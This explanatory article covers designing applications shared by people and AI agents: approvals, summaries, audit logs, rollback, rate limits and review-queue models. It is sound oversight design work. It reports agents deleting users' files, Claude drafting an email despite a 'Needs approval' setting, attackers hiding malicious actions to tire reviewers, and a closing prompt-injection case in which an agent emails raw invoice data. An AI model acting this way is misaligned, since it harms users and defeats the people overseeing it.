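# Designing software that people and AI agents use together: approvals, activity summaries, audit logs and rollback

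## What it means for a person and an agent to share an application

Developers built customer databases, booking systems and shared calendars for people at a screen. Many of these applications now have a second kind of user, the AI agent. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal that a person sets. It may work on the same records as the person, often under the same account, and it can make changes faster than the person can read them. Applications shared in this way usually offer some mix of approval before an action, summaries of what the agent did, audit logs, and ways to reverse a change.

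An invented case makes the situation concrete. A clerk at an insurance broker looks after 6,000 customer records. One morning the clerk asks an agent to put the addresses into one format, fill in missing postcodes and merge duplicate entries. The agent makes one change per second. Meanwhile the clerk answers the phone and corrects records by hand, in the same application and under the same login. (The broker, the clerk and all their figures are invented.)

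A language model on its own only produces text. To change a record, it has to produce a tool call, a structured request to read or change something, made up of an operation's name and its arguments. The clerk's agent might call `update_customer` with a customer number, the field "postcode" and the new value. The harness, the program around the model, carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next call. The harness can also refuse a call or hold it until a person has answered.

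A person and an agent share an application when both read and change its records. In the broker's application, every change takes effect immediately. A colleague may post a letter to the new address a minute after the agent enters it, and the agent may merge a record with another while the clerk is still editing it. By contrast, a coding agent at a command line, the setting in which many programmers first used agents, typically works alone in a folder of files. Nobody else depends on its changes until the programmer has read the differences and decided whether to keep them.

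Software that only suggests edits also differs from a shared application, where an agent's change stays in the records even if nobody reads it. *WebMCP* (Walderman, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a code review page on which an agent adds a proposed edit and the reviewer accepts, modifies or rejects it. The code doesn't change until the reviewer acts, so an unread suggestion does no harm.

### Three routes to the same record

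The clerk's agent could use the application as the clerk does, through the screen. InfoQ (2026) describes how the agent downloads the page's code, works out what each button is for, takes screenshots, and estimates the coordinates at which to simulate a mouse click. This method is attractive mainly because it needs no help from the application's developer, but a shift in the layout or an advertisement that loads late can break the whole sequence. The application also receives clicks and keystrokes much like the clerk's own, so it may be unable to distinguish the agent's changes from the clerk's.

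In the second route, the agent bypasses the screen and sends its calls straight to the application's server, commonly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a convention from the AI company Anthropic for connecting models to outside tools. The calls are exact, and the server can give the agent its own identity. But Walderman and colleagues point out that this exchange has no user interface. Unless somebody builds a display for it, the clerk can see that records changed but not what changed them.

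On the third route, the page that the clerk has open offers tools to the agent. WebMCP, a proposal from engineers at Microsoft and Google, would make this a standard browser feature. It borrows only the way of describing a tool from MCP. The page's script registers each tool with a name, a description in ordinary language, a specification of the arguments, and the function to run. The agent gets the list from the browser and picks a tool. The browser then runs the function inside the page and returns the result. Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP*, a demonstration site, has a booking page with a tool named `bookSlot`. The agent gives the tool a date, a time, a name and an email address, and doesn't have to find the right button.

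Because the function runs in the open page, the clerk can watch the screen change. Walderman and colleagues imagine a design site where an agent makes three versions of a flyer and the edits appear as a batch of "uncommitted" changes that the user can review or undo. But Google Chrome (2026) warns developers that an agent in the browser can act within the user's logged-in session. The broker's server would then receive every change from the clerk's account, whether the clerk or the agent made it.

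WebMCP is still a draft. The specification, *WebMCP*, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) Web Machine Learning Community Group, carries a notice that it is neither a W3C standard nor on the way to becoming one. Chrome has offered WebMCP since version 149 in an origin trial, a public test for which websites sign up (Google Chrome, 2026). The unofficial guide *WebMCP* also lists a trial in Microsoft's Edge and support in the ChatGPT desktop application, as of 5 November 2026.

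Apple's Safari team came out against the proposal in June 2026, as Grigsby reported in *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* (2026). The team argues that a page agents find hard to use has a gap in its markup, and that fixing the markup would also help people who rely on screen readers. hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics* quotes another objection that bears directly on approvals: an agent chooses a tool by its description, but there is no guarantee that the tool's behavior matches that description.

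In W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), the public record of a Technical Architecture Group review, supporters have answered the first point. Yoav Weiss, who is deploying WebMCP on many Shopify storefronts, argued that no fixed set of markup could cover all the operations that shops already offer to agents. Idan Levin cited his own company's benchmark, in which agents working from page structure took four to five times as long as agents using WebMCP tools. The architecture group had not reached a verdict by 26 October. In an interim comment, it accepted that WebMCP addresses a real problem but was concerned that sites would describe functions to agents that human users cannot find or reach.

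### How a page asks the user to confirm

A page can use WebMCP to bring the clerk into a decision by labelling a tool. Google Chrome (2026) advises developers to set `consequentialHint` on a tool that does something significant or hard to undo, such as transferring money, so that the agent or the browser can ask the user before running it. Another label, `readOnlyHint`, marks a tool that changes nothing. Because these labels are hints, an application that relied on them alone would depend on every agent to respect them. Google Chrome's *Build your user's agentic workflows with WebMCP tools* (2026) therefore tells developers to enforce the limits in the application's own code, which must check authority and tie each approval to the exact plan that the user approved.

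The other way works in the middle of a call. Suppose the agent calls a tool that merges two customer entries. The page's function can pause, use `requestUserInteraction()` to show the entries side by side in a dialog, and wait until the clerk presses "merge" or "cancel". The agent receives only the outcome. In W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), a record of the group's May meeting, Brandon Walderman of Microsoft described this as an ordinary tool call from the agent's side, with a user stepping in.

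The method works only if the clerk is looking at the page. Someone who directs the agent from a chat application on a phone would not see the dialog. The group has been working on a replacement, `requestUserInput()`, with that case in mind. According to the minutes of the June meeting, W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), members agreed to specify its "interactive" mode first, which still works through the page. They postponed discussion of two other modes, which would pass a form or a link to the person through the agent. A developer who builds confirmation into a page today will probably have to rewrite it.

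### Magentic-UI, a worked example

Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft, has a fuller interface. Its window has three parts: a list of sessions on the left, the agent's messages and a text box in the middle, and a live web browser on the right that both the person and the agent can operate (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025).

The person types a task, and the agent may ask a question if the task is unclear. The agent then writes a plan that lists its intended steps in plain sentences, which the person can edit directly or change by sending a message. It doesn't carry out any steps until the person accepts the plan. The researchers preferred sentences to program code because users can understand them more easily, though sentences are somewhat less flexible. For the clerk, this would be the easiest time to tell the agent to leave closed accounts alone.

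While the plan runs, the person can pause it or start clicking in the browser, and the agent gives up control. A notice then tells the person to inform the agent of anything they change. Any shared application has to keep the agent informed of such changes, because an agent that misses a correction will keep working from old data. This agent can also interrupt the person, but it is instructed to try other means before asking for help.

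The developer labels each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible, and approvals depend on that label. Uploading a file is labeled always irreversible, so the person must approve it. Scrolling is never irreversible and goes ahead immediately. Clicking a button is possibly irreversible, so a second language model judges whether to ask the person. The person can also run several tasks at the same time, and the list of sessions shows which are waiting for an answer.

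The researchers tested the value of this help on 162 questions from GAIA, a set of research tasks for AI assistants. The agent completed 30.3% of them alone and 51.9% with a simulated user, a language model that had notes on how to solve each question, although the agent asked for help in only a tenth of the tasks. Some of the gain came from the simulated user supplying a final answer when the agent gave none, which happened in 18% of tasks.

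Twelve people also tried the system for an hour each. Half saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping basket, but several wanted to approve payments. Four asked for a third choice besides yes and no, and four wanted to return to a finished step, change it and rerun the task from there. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) later found that users who checked the agent's work in this interface missed small but important errors.

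Magentic-UI uses a browser that is separate from the user's own and has none of the user's saved logins. This is an important difference from the broker's application, where the clerk's agent has no such separation.

### Partial autonomy

Much of the current thinking about such interfaces goes back to a June 2025 talk by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Academic researchers had discussed semi-autonomous agents for decades, but Karpathy gave application developers a simple way to think about them. According to Wang (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*, he called for applications with "partial autonomy", in which the user decides how much to hand over by setting an "autonomy slider". One example was the code editor Cursor, whose settings range from completing what the programmer is typing to a full agent mode. At the broker, a low setting might have the agent propose one postcode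 at a time. At the highest setting, it would work through all 6,000 records and report at the end.

Karpathy's reason was that a product has to work every time, whereas a demonstration only has to work once. A Waymo prototype completed a ride without human intervention in 2014, yet self-driving cars still needed years of work. He argued that until products were that reliable, the AI would generate work and the person would verify it, and that they would get more done if they repeated this loop faster. He concluded that developers should make checking quick and easy, and keep the AI "on tight leash".

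Models have become far more capable since then, which weakens the part of the argument that rests on unreliable output. But there are other reasons to have a person decide. In the Magentic-UI study, most people who edited a plan did so to add their own preferences, which a better model would still have to learn from them.

The larger change is that a person may not be there to check the agent's work. In August 2025, Walderman and colleagues explicitly excluded unattended agents from their goals for WebMCP. By May 2026, the W3C group was discussing growing interest in automated use, and the internet company Cloudflare had added experimental WebMCP support to a browser that runs without a screen. Even when a clerk is present, they cannot read one change per second.

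### The four controls

Suppose the agent merges the records of two customers who share a name. An approval gate, which holds a proposed action until a reviewer allows or refuses it, could prevent the merge. An activity summary, a short account of the agent's work written for a person, could alert the clerk to the merge that afternoon. If a customer complains in March, the audit log, a lasting record of who did what, when and on whose authority, should show how the two records became one. Rollback would return the data to an earlier recorded state and separate the records again. But if a letter with one customer's details has already gone to the other, rollback cannot undo that. The broker can then only offer compensation, a new action such as an apology or a refund that offsets the harm without restoring the earlier state.

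| Control | When it acts | What it needs from the person | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | Before the action takes effect | A decision on the proposed action, with enough attention to notice a bad one | Stop an action that the reviewer wrongly allows, or one that never reaches the gate |
| Activity summary | During the agent's work or after it | Time to read, and enough knowledge of the records to spot a mistake | Prevent or undo a change, or reveal an error that it leaves out |
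| Audit log | Records each action as it happens; people consult it later | A reason to look, and the skill to search it | Stop an action, or repair the damage by itself |
| Reversal (rollback or compensation) | After the change has taken effect | Noticing the problem, and deciding how much to reverse | Recall a letter, or make someone forget what they have read |

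## How fast agents act and how much people can review

Four quantities describe how well a person can keep up with an agent. The action rate is the number of changes an agent makes in a given time. Review time is how long a person takes to decide on one change, and review capacity is the number of decisions that person can make in an hour. Detection delay is the time between the first wrong change and when a person or program notices it and stops the agent.

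The clerk's agent makes one change per second, or 3,600 an hour, so it would finish the 6,000 records in 100 minutes if each needed one change. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured a median of 33.2 seconds per decision on an approval screen they designed. At that speed, a reviewer makes about 108 decisions an hour, enough to cover 3% of the changes the agent makes in that time. One person would need about 55 hours to review all 6,000 changes, and keeping pace with the agent would take 34 people.

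This rough estimate probably overstates how much the clerk can review. The clerk also has to answer the phone, and the median doesn't reflect the few decisions that take much longer. A faster prompt wouldn't help much. People in the same study needed 16.3 seconds with a conventional prompt, and at that speed the clerk could still review only 6% of the changes.

### The load that agents create

*Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a single agent could in theory send a database hundreds or thousands of requests a second. Many of these requests are trial and error, because an agent that doesn't know how a database is organised finds out by querying it. The researchers ran OpenAI's o3 model twice on each of 22 tasks that involved two databases. It averaged 12.67 queries per run, of which 1.26 attempted the full query. In most of the others, it looked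 through tables and columns or tried out part of an answer. Hints about where to find the data reduced the number of queries by 18%.

Queries of this kind don't change the records, so few of them would need approval at the broker. But agents also experiment with changes. Neon, a database company, lets users split a database into separate working copies, called branches. Liu and colleagues observed that agents there created 20 times as many branches as humans and performed 50 times as many rollbacks. If every trial change needed approval, reviewers would spend most of their time on changes that the agent was about to discard anyway.

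Software releases show how quickly the load can grow. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) reports that Guillermo Rauch of the hosting company Vercel put its traffic at about six million deployments a day in June 2026. Coding agents triggered more than half of them, up from under 3% six months earlier. Many of these deployments are previews that never reach a live site, so the figures don't show how often agents change working products. Review doesn't seem to have kept up. paddo also cites data on 22,000 developers from the analytics company Faros AI, in which the number of changes merged without review rose by 31.3%.

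### When the queue outgrows the reviewer

An application can send only some of the agent's changes for approval. The backlog is then the old backlog plus new requests, minus the requests people have dealt with, and it never goes below zero. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) uses this rule in a simulation of software teams. The table applies it to the broker's 100-minute job, with one reviewer who does nothing else. The shares of changes sent for approval are invented.

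| Share of changes sent for approval | Requests per hour | Requests waiting when the agent finishes | Time to clear them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 72 | None, if requests arrive evenly | None |
| 5% | 180 | 119 | 1.1 hours |
| 10% | 360 | 419 | 3.9 hours |
| 100% | 3,600 | 5,819 | 54 hours |

These figures assume the agent moves on to other records while a request is pending. If it stops at every request instead, no backlog forms, but the agent loses most of its speed. With 5% of changes sent for approval, the job would take about 4.4 hours.

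In practice requests arrive unevenly, and the wait becomes long well before the reviewer reaches full capacity. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for enforcing rules on agents, treats approvals as a standard queueing problem with random arrivals and random review times. For a single reviewer, its formula reduces to:

average wait = (λ ÷ μ) ÷ (μ − λ)

Here λ is the number of requests per hour and μ is the number of decisions the reviewer can make per hour. With μ at 108, sending 2% of changes for approval gives a long-run average wait of 66 seconds. The average rises to 2.7 minutes at 2.5% and 14 minutes at 2.9%. Once λ reaches μ, the queue keeps growing for as long as the agent works. A developer who adds a rule about what needs approval therefore also affects how many reviewers are needed.

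As agents get faster, people can review a smaller share of their changes. At ten changes per second, the broker's reviewer could cover only 0.3%. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) shows that the share people review must fall towards zero if demand keeps growing and capacity does not, and proposes a cap on the material that an institution accepts for human review.

An application also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers in time. *SARC* recommends refusing them. In its worked example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to 600 seconds for a manager, and the system denies it if the manager hasn't answered by then. If the system allowed such orders instead, they would go through without review when reviewers were busiest. But refusal also blocks legitimate work whenever reviewers are overloaded.

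A long queue also gives reviewers a reason to spend less time on each item. In the queueing model of *Queue & AI* (2026), time spent checking one output delays every other waiting task, so careful checking causes more total delay when the queue is longer. Some users give up on approvals altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval when the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

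### A model of a tiring reviewer

If reviewers run out of attention, sending them more actions for approval could make a system less safe. Turan (2026) explored this possibility in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a simulation published in June. It uses 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, of which Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. The set is deliberately difficult, with 54 ambiguous actions (such as installing a software package), 23 disguised or hostile ones, and 12 that look alarming but are harmless.

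A program gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest. Actions that score below a chosen threshold run immediately, and the others go to a reviewer. The scores were too unreliable for the program to decide alone, because it could stop every dangerous action only by sending nearly every safe one to the reviewer too.

The simulated reviewer starts out perfect and then tires. The chance of catching a dangerous action at the *n*th review is:

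r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

The reviewer's capacity, C, is the number of reviews they can do before their attention starts to fall. With C at 25, the reviewer gets the first 25 decisions right. Reliability then drops by 2 percentage points with each review, to 80% at the 35th, 50% at the 50th and a floor of 20% at the 65th. The average over all 125 actions is about 48%.

Turan then varied the threshold and counted the dangerous actions that either the program or the tired reviewer let through.

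| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Safest share to send for review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything goes to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, escalating all actions lets more dangerous ones through than escalating about two thirds of them. But this result follows from the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed rather than fitted to data from people. The percentages are also not usable as estimates for a real application, because two thirds of the actions in the set (83 of 125) are dangerous, far more than the clerk's agent would propose, and the formula assumes the reviewer never recovers after a break.

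The order of review also matters because, under this formula, a low-risk request does harm only by tiring the reviewer before a more dangerous one arrives. If the reviewer saw the requests with the highest risk scores first, adding low-risk ones at the end could not make the earlier decisions worse, and escalating everything would no longer be the less safe choice. An application can't fully sort requests that are still arriving, but it can show the riskiest waiting request first.

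The simulation also shows how an attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. With C at 25, a cautious policy that sends 88% of routine actions for review gives the attack a 40% chance of success when the attacker adds 50 harmless actions. A selective policy that sends 26% keeps the chance at zero until the attacker has added about 100. By about 250, the attack succeeds about 80% of the time under either policy.

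Turan separately tested whether reviewers would agree on which actions are risky, using three reviewer personas played by a language model. Their labels for the 125 actions agreed moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The "pragmatic" persona called 87 actions safe, while the "cautious" one called only 45 safe. Because the reviewers were simulated, these results are weak evidence of how much human reviewers would disagree.

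Some experimental evidence supports selective review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports a 2025 experiment on detecting covert misbehavior, in which sending selected cases to people caught about 15% more of it than spreading the same human effort over every case. The experiment made this comparison only once, at one setting, with false alarms held to 1%. The result is consistent with Turan's model but doesn't establish what share of cases people should review.

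### Changes made before anyone notices

When nobody reviews changes in advance, the number at risk is the action rate multiplied by the time it takes to detect a mistake. Suppose the clerk's agent misreads the postcode format and the clerk notices after 20 minutes (an invented delay). At one change per second, the agent has by then made 1,200 changes. Some may be correct, but all are suspect until somebody can tell which are wrong. Checking them at 33.2 seconds each would take about 11 hours.

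People often take longer than 20 minutes to notice a problem, because they hand work to an agent so that they can do something else. In November 2026 the law professor William Baude asked Anthropic's Claude to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes. Cross (2026) reports in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that Baude returned from lunch to find that Claude had deleted his current syllabus and a year of other notes. He recovered them from Dropbox's version history.

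An agent can do all its damage before anyone can react. In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, or about 468 a second. At that rate, it would delete about 15,500 files in the 33.2 seconds a reviewer needs for one decision.

The fullest account is Antipov (2026), *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*. The developer had asked the agent to update a mirror, a second copy of the project. The existing script could not do this in place, so the agent wrote a new one that deleted the old copy first. That copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted the files it found there. It had already finished when the agent told the developer to stop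 and read because it had broken something.

All of this evidence comes from the developer. The script logged 55,550 deletions, including 7,332 from the old mirror, and the developer believes the other 48,218 were live files. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the Reddit post has since been deleted. Antipov found no independent confirmation of the scale in September, and Cross still described the account as unverified in mid-November. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* adds that the file deletions made the project's file history unrecoverable, but it relies on TechRadar's report.

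The account is unconfirmed, but it shows a problem with how developers measure the action rate. One script made the deletions, so a limit on the number of commands would have counted very little activity, and an approval gate would have shown the reviewer a script to run, not the tens of thousands of deletions. A useful limit has to count the files or records that change.

### Limits on the rate itself

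An application can slow the agent down to reduce both the review queue and the number of changes at risk. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum review load for each person and tracking how long requests have been waiting, how quickly people approve them, and how many planted errors they catch. When the load exceeds the maximum, the system should slow the agents, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers.

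A quota limits how many records each agent may change in a given period. The formula for changes at risk helps to set it. If the broker expects a 20-minute detection delay and can tolerate 100 suspect changes, the agent may make at most five changes a minute (all invented figures). The drawback is that the 6,000 records now take 20 hours. The server must also be able to distinguish the agent's changes from everyone else's. Under a shared login, the clerk's own corrections would count against the quota, and the account could be blocked while the clerk is on a call. An agent that can start other agents could multiply its quota, so Reid and colleagues also recommend limiting how many can run at once.

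As with approvals, the application's own code should enforce the quota, because an agent told to work slowly may still write a script that acts quickly. *SARC* ranks an instruction in the agent's prompt as the weakest place for a rule and a check outside the agent's process as the strongest.

A cap on records per batch limits the damage even when errors take a long time to detect. If the agent must stop after changing 50 records and wait for the clerk to check a sample, no more than 50 records are at risk, however long the clerk takes. The server should count the affected records before carrying out a call, because a single request to update every customer in a region could otherwise count as one change.

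Small batches require many checks, so a developer might increase the batch size from 20 records to 200 and then 2,000. Amazon releases software in a similar way, according to paddo, starting with one machine, then moving to one small region, and waiting hours between steps. This approach works well for mistakes that affect most records, such as a misread postcode format, but badly for rare ones. A mistake that affects one record in a thousand has about a 2% chance of appearing in the first 20.

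With an automatic stop, the delay in detecting a problem depends on a program rather than a person. The program counts changes over a short period and, when the count passes a threshold, suspends the agent's write permission until a person restores it. At the speed reported in the September incident, a program that stopped the agent after 100 deletions would have acted in about a fifth of a second. One that checked the count only once a minute could have let 28,000 deletions through.

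paddo reports that the payments company Stripe released its payment software 5,978 times in a year and automatically reversed 1,100 of those releases after they failed checks, though Stripe did not say how many were false alarms. An emergency switch must be in place before it is needed, because adding one later could mean releasing new software during a failure. A stop triggered only by bursts of activity would miss the clerk's most likely problem, which is an agent merging the wrong customers at its usual speed of one per second.

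None of these limits prevents an agent from repeating an action. Suppose the agent sends a server a refund request, and the connection drops before the reply arrives. The agent can't tell whether the refund went through, so it may send the request again. To make retries safe, the harness attaches a unique identifier, known as an idempotency key, to the first request and reuses it for every retry. The server stores the key with the result, and when the same key arrives again, it returns the stored result instead of issuing a second refund.

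The harness should create the idempotency key, because a model that replans the step may generate a different one, and the server would treat the retry as a new request. The server should save the key and the change together, so that a crash cannot leave one without the other, and reject any request that reuses a key with different arguments. Keys are needed for actions that do harm when repeated, such as paying a customer, but not for harmless repeats such as entering the same postcode.

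## What an approval covers

An approval is a reviewer's decision to let a specific action happen once. It covers one operation with exact arguments, on the records as they stood when the reviewer looked at them. For example, if a clerk approves a merge of customers 4018 and 4771, the agent may carry out that merge, but it may not merge 4018 with anyone else or repeat the merge after somebody has separated the two records.

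Many products use the word "approval" loosely. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask a person for approval before some actions. Depending on the product, the person may be approving a single command, a plan, a set of file changes or wider access for the agent.

### Decisions that resemble an approval

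A standing permission covers actions that nobody has seen yet. Wang and colleagues found that the choice products most often add to yes and no is one such as "always allow", which approves a whole type of action instead of a single action. In the toolkit that OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes, this choice lasts for the rest of the agent's run, even if the developer saves the run and resumes it later. A clerk who selected it for one merge would let the agent merge any two customer records until the run ended.

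Such permissions can be hard to withdraw. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Once Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, had permission to delete files in a folder, they found no way to revoke it within the application. New sessions started without the permission, but old sessions kept it if the user went back to them.

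Standing permissions are still useful because they spare the reviewer from having to approve harmless actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends that the harness first block anything on a forbidden list, then run anything on an allowed list, and send the remaining actions to a person.

Authorization is the actor's right to perform the action. If only managers at the broker may merge customers, the clerk's approval should not make a merge possible. A manager may have that right and still want to approve each merge that an agent proposes, so the application has to check both the right and the approval. The blog post *AI Agent Approval Prompts Are Not Authorization* uses the term instead for the limited authority that an approval creates. It argues that a click on a vague prompt such as "Allow shell command?" doesn't establish what the person allowed.

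An "are you sure?" dialog asks people to confirm an action they started themselves. A clerk who presses "delete" already knows which customer to delete and why, so the dialog only has to catch a mistaken click. When an agent proposes a deletion, the clerk may be learning of it for the first time, so the approval screen has to supply all the facts the clerk would otherwise already know.

People approve a plan before its details are known. In a system such as Magentic-UI, a plan might include the step "merge duplicate customers", but the agent finds the duplicates later. A clerk who accepts the plan approves the method and not any particular merge. Conditions can also change after someone has checked a plan. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) gives the example of an agent that loses permission to query a database between planning the query and running it. The paper recommends repeating the security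 checks immediately before each sensitive action.

A setting's name doesn't guarantee that a person will decide. Michael and Roesner chose "Needs approval" in the Claude chatbot, but Claude still created an email draft without requesting approval. When they asked why, the reply was that Claude had inferred permission from their request. A draft does little harm, but the only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users had no way to require approval every time.

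### From proposal to record

Suppose the agent finds two entries that seem to belong to the same customer. A sound approval would then go as follows.

1. The agent calls `merge_customers` with two customer numbers. The harness has a rule that merges need approval, so it doesn't run the call.
2. The harness saves the exact call, together with the current version number of each record.
3. The clerk sees both records side by side, the merged record that would result, and any details that the merge would discard.
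4. The clerk allows the merge, refuses it, or edits it, for example to keep the other phone number. An edit creates a new call, which the harness saves in place of the old one.
5. Just before the merge, the server checks that the clerk has the right to approve it, that nobody has used the approval already, that it hasn't expired, and that neither record has changed. If a check fails, the merge doesn't happen.
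6. The server merges the records once.
7. The harness records who decided what, when, and what happened afterwards.

The harness saves the call in step 2 because a model that resumes after a pause might generate a slightly different one. The design in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) stores the tool's name, its arguments and the records they refer to, then resumes from that copy. Storing customer numbers is safer than storing names, since "the Patel record" could match a different customer by the time the clerk answers.

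Current products often give the reviewer in step 3 little help. Wang and colleagues found that some prompts contain only a question about whether to allow the action, while many others show the raw text of a command. The clerk would learn almost nothing from a raw call with two customer numbers. Previews that show the text before and after a change are more informative, but products use them mostly for file edits.

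*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) proposes stating the result as a list of permitted changes. In one example, invoice 4711 goes from "pending" to "paid" and all other data in the comparison stays the same. The list helps the reviewer, and software can later compare it with what happened.

LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the documentation for a widely used agent toolkit, describes four answers a reviewer can give in step 4: approve the call, edit it, reject it with feedback, or respond in place of the tool. "Respond" is for tools that ask the person a question and shouldn't be used to refuse an action. If the clerk used it to write "don't merge these", the agent would receive the message as the result of a successful call. LangChain also recommends keeping edits small, because a large change may lead the model to reconsider its approach and run the tool again.

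Models usually respect a refusal. In tests for *DelegationBench* (2026), no model took a denied action in 268 episodes, though some asked again after receiving approval. A sample of that size can't rule out a failure rate of around 1.4%, so the harness should still block refused calls itself.

In a shared application, the checks in step 5 are essential because the clerk and colleagues keep editing records while a request waits. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) reproduced this problem with live models. One agent session read a file and asked to change it. While that request was pending, a second session obtained approval for its own change and saved it. When the first approval came through, the software confirmed the user, the file, the type of operation and the permission, then overwrote the newer version. Nobody had withdrawn the first approval, but it applied to an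 outdated version of the file.

Only one live run reached that point, so it shows that the error is possible but not how common it is. In 300 constructed cases, comparing version numbers blocked all 160 outdated changes and allowed all 140 valid ones. The server must make the comparison and the change in one indivisible step, or another edit could arrive between them.

Checking only whether the target record has changed may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues consider a company that blocks a supplier after somebody has approved payment of its invoice. The invoice has not changed, but there is no longer a valid reason to pay it. Their system, EffectMatch, therefore ties each approval to the state of the task as a whole. Developers have to decide which other records the reviewer's decision depended on and include those in the check.

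An action can also do more than the reviewer approved. Many databases have triggers, rules that automatically make a further change, so marking an invoice as paid might also create a notification that nobody approved. Where possible, EffectMatch makes the changes provisionally, compares them with the approved list and cancels them all if they don't match. In tests on 15 database and business tasks, it rejected all 144 incorrect results and accepted all 45 correct ones. It cannot cancel a payment that another company's server has already accepted, so in such cases it can only limit the request beforehand and stop later steps if the outcome is wrong or unclear.

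The software also needs to enforce step 6's limit of one use per approval. When Zhang and colleagues removed that check from EffectMatch and reused an old approval, the action happened a second time in all 20 trials.

The record in step 7 should also cover what happened after the approval. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) distinguishes between an action that is allowed to run, one that has run, an outcome that someone has observed, and an outcome that is acceptable. If the clerk approved a merge just before the server failed, a colleague couldn't tell from the approval alone whether the merge took place.

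### When the reviewer is away

An action that needs approval waits until someone answers. In OpenAI's toolkit, the run pauses at the end of the agent's turn and returns a list of pending requests. The clerk can answer some and leave the rest, and the calls with answers can continue. In the design from *Agent-First Tool API*, the agent receives a reference number for the pending request and can move on to other records in the meantime.

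Some approvals take days, for instance because the only manager who can give them is on leave. The harness then saves the state of the run to a database and shuts the process down. When the answer arrives, it loads the saved state and continues from the same call. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes a service that can hold a task for months or years. In its example, an expense claim waits up to seven days for approval. The workflow sends a reminder after four hours and alerts a manager after 24. If no answer arrives in time, it ends without processing the claim. For sensitive actions, the same page shows how to require several approvers and prevent one person from approving twice.

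The software may change during a long wait for approval. OpenAI recommends storing a version number with each saved run and keeping the old version of the toolkit installed to finish the run. It also warns that the saved state includes the application's own data, so developers should avoid putting passwords or other secrets there.

According to LangChain's documentation, a developer can write a rule for whether a call needs approval, and the software evaluates this rule again when the run resumes. If the call no longer needs approval under the rule, it runs even if the reviewer refused it. Suppose the broker required approval only for records edited in the last 24 hours. If the agent requested a merge on Monday and the clerk refused it on Wednesday, with no edits in between, the merge would still go ahead. The harness should decide once whether a call needs approval and save that decision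 with the call.

Requests and approvals need separate deadlines. A request expires if nobody answers it in time, as in the purchase order example in *SARC*, and an approval expires if the action doesn't run soon enough afterwards. The approval deadline protects against changes that the version numbers don't capture, such as when a customer objects to a merge by phone and nobody records the objection.

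A time limit on approvals can't replace the version check. According to *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, a short limit would reject approvals from people who reviewed carefully, while a long one would leave time for somebody else to edit the record.

### One decision for many actions

A single approval can cover several actions if it specifies all of them. In European payment law, for example, *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication* requires that the payer be aware of the amount and the payee, and that the payment provider generate a code specific to both. Changing either one invalidates the code. For a batch of payments, the code is specific to the total amount and the named payees.

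The rule for batches refers to the total, not to each payment, so on a literal reading two payees could swap amounts without invalidating the code. To avoid this gap when the agent proposes 50 new postcodes, the broker should have the approval list all 50 customer numbers, each with the old and new postcodes. If the clerk corrects one of those records before the batch runs, the server can leave it out and change the other 49. If the changes depend on each other, such as moving money between two accounts, the server should cancel the whole batch.

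A clerk who presses "approve" on the request "Fix every postcode in Leeds" is granting a standing permission, because the agent will decide later which records it applies to.

Approving requests in a batch saves time only if the reviewer reads some lines less carefully, and one unusual change is easy to miss in a list of 50. Software can group requests on one screen and still take a separate answer for each. LangChain does this by default, with answers in the same order as the calls, though it now recommends that new agents give each call its own request and identifier. With separate requests, if a developer submits several answers together and one is invalid, the other calls may run but still appear as pending. Answering them again will run them twice.

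### A permitted step in a forbidden task

The approval flow described so far works only if a reviewer can judge an action by looking at it. Hossain and colleagues describe a case where the reviewer cannot. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an external auditor. Malicious instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The agent has permission to use the email tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary.

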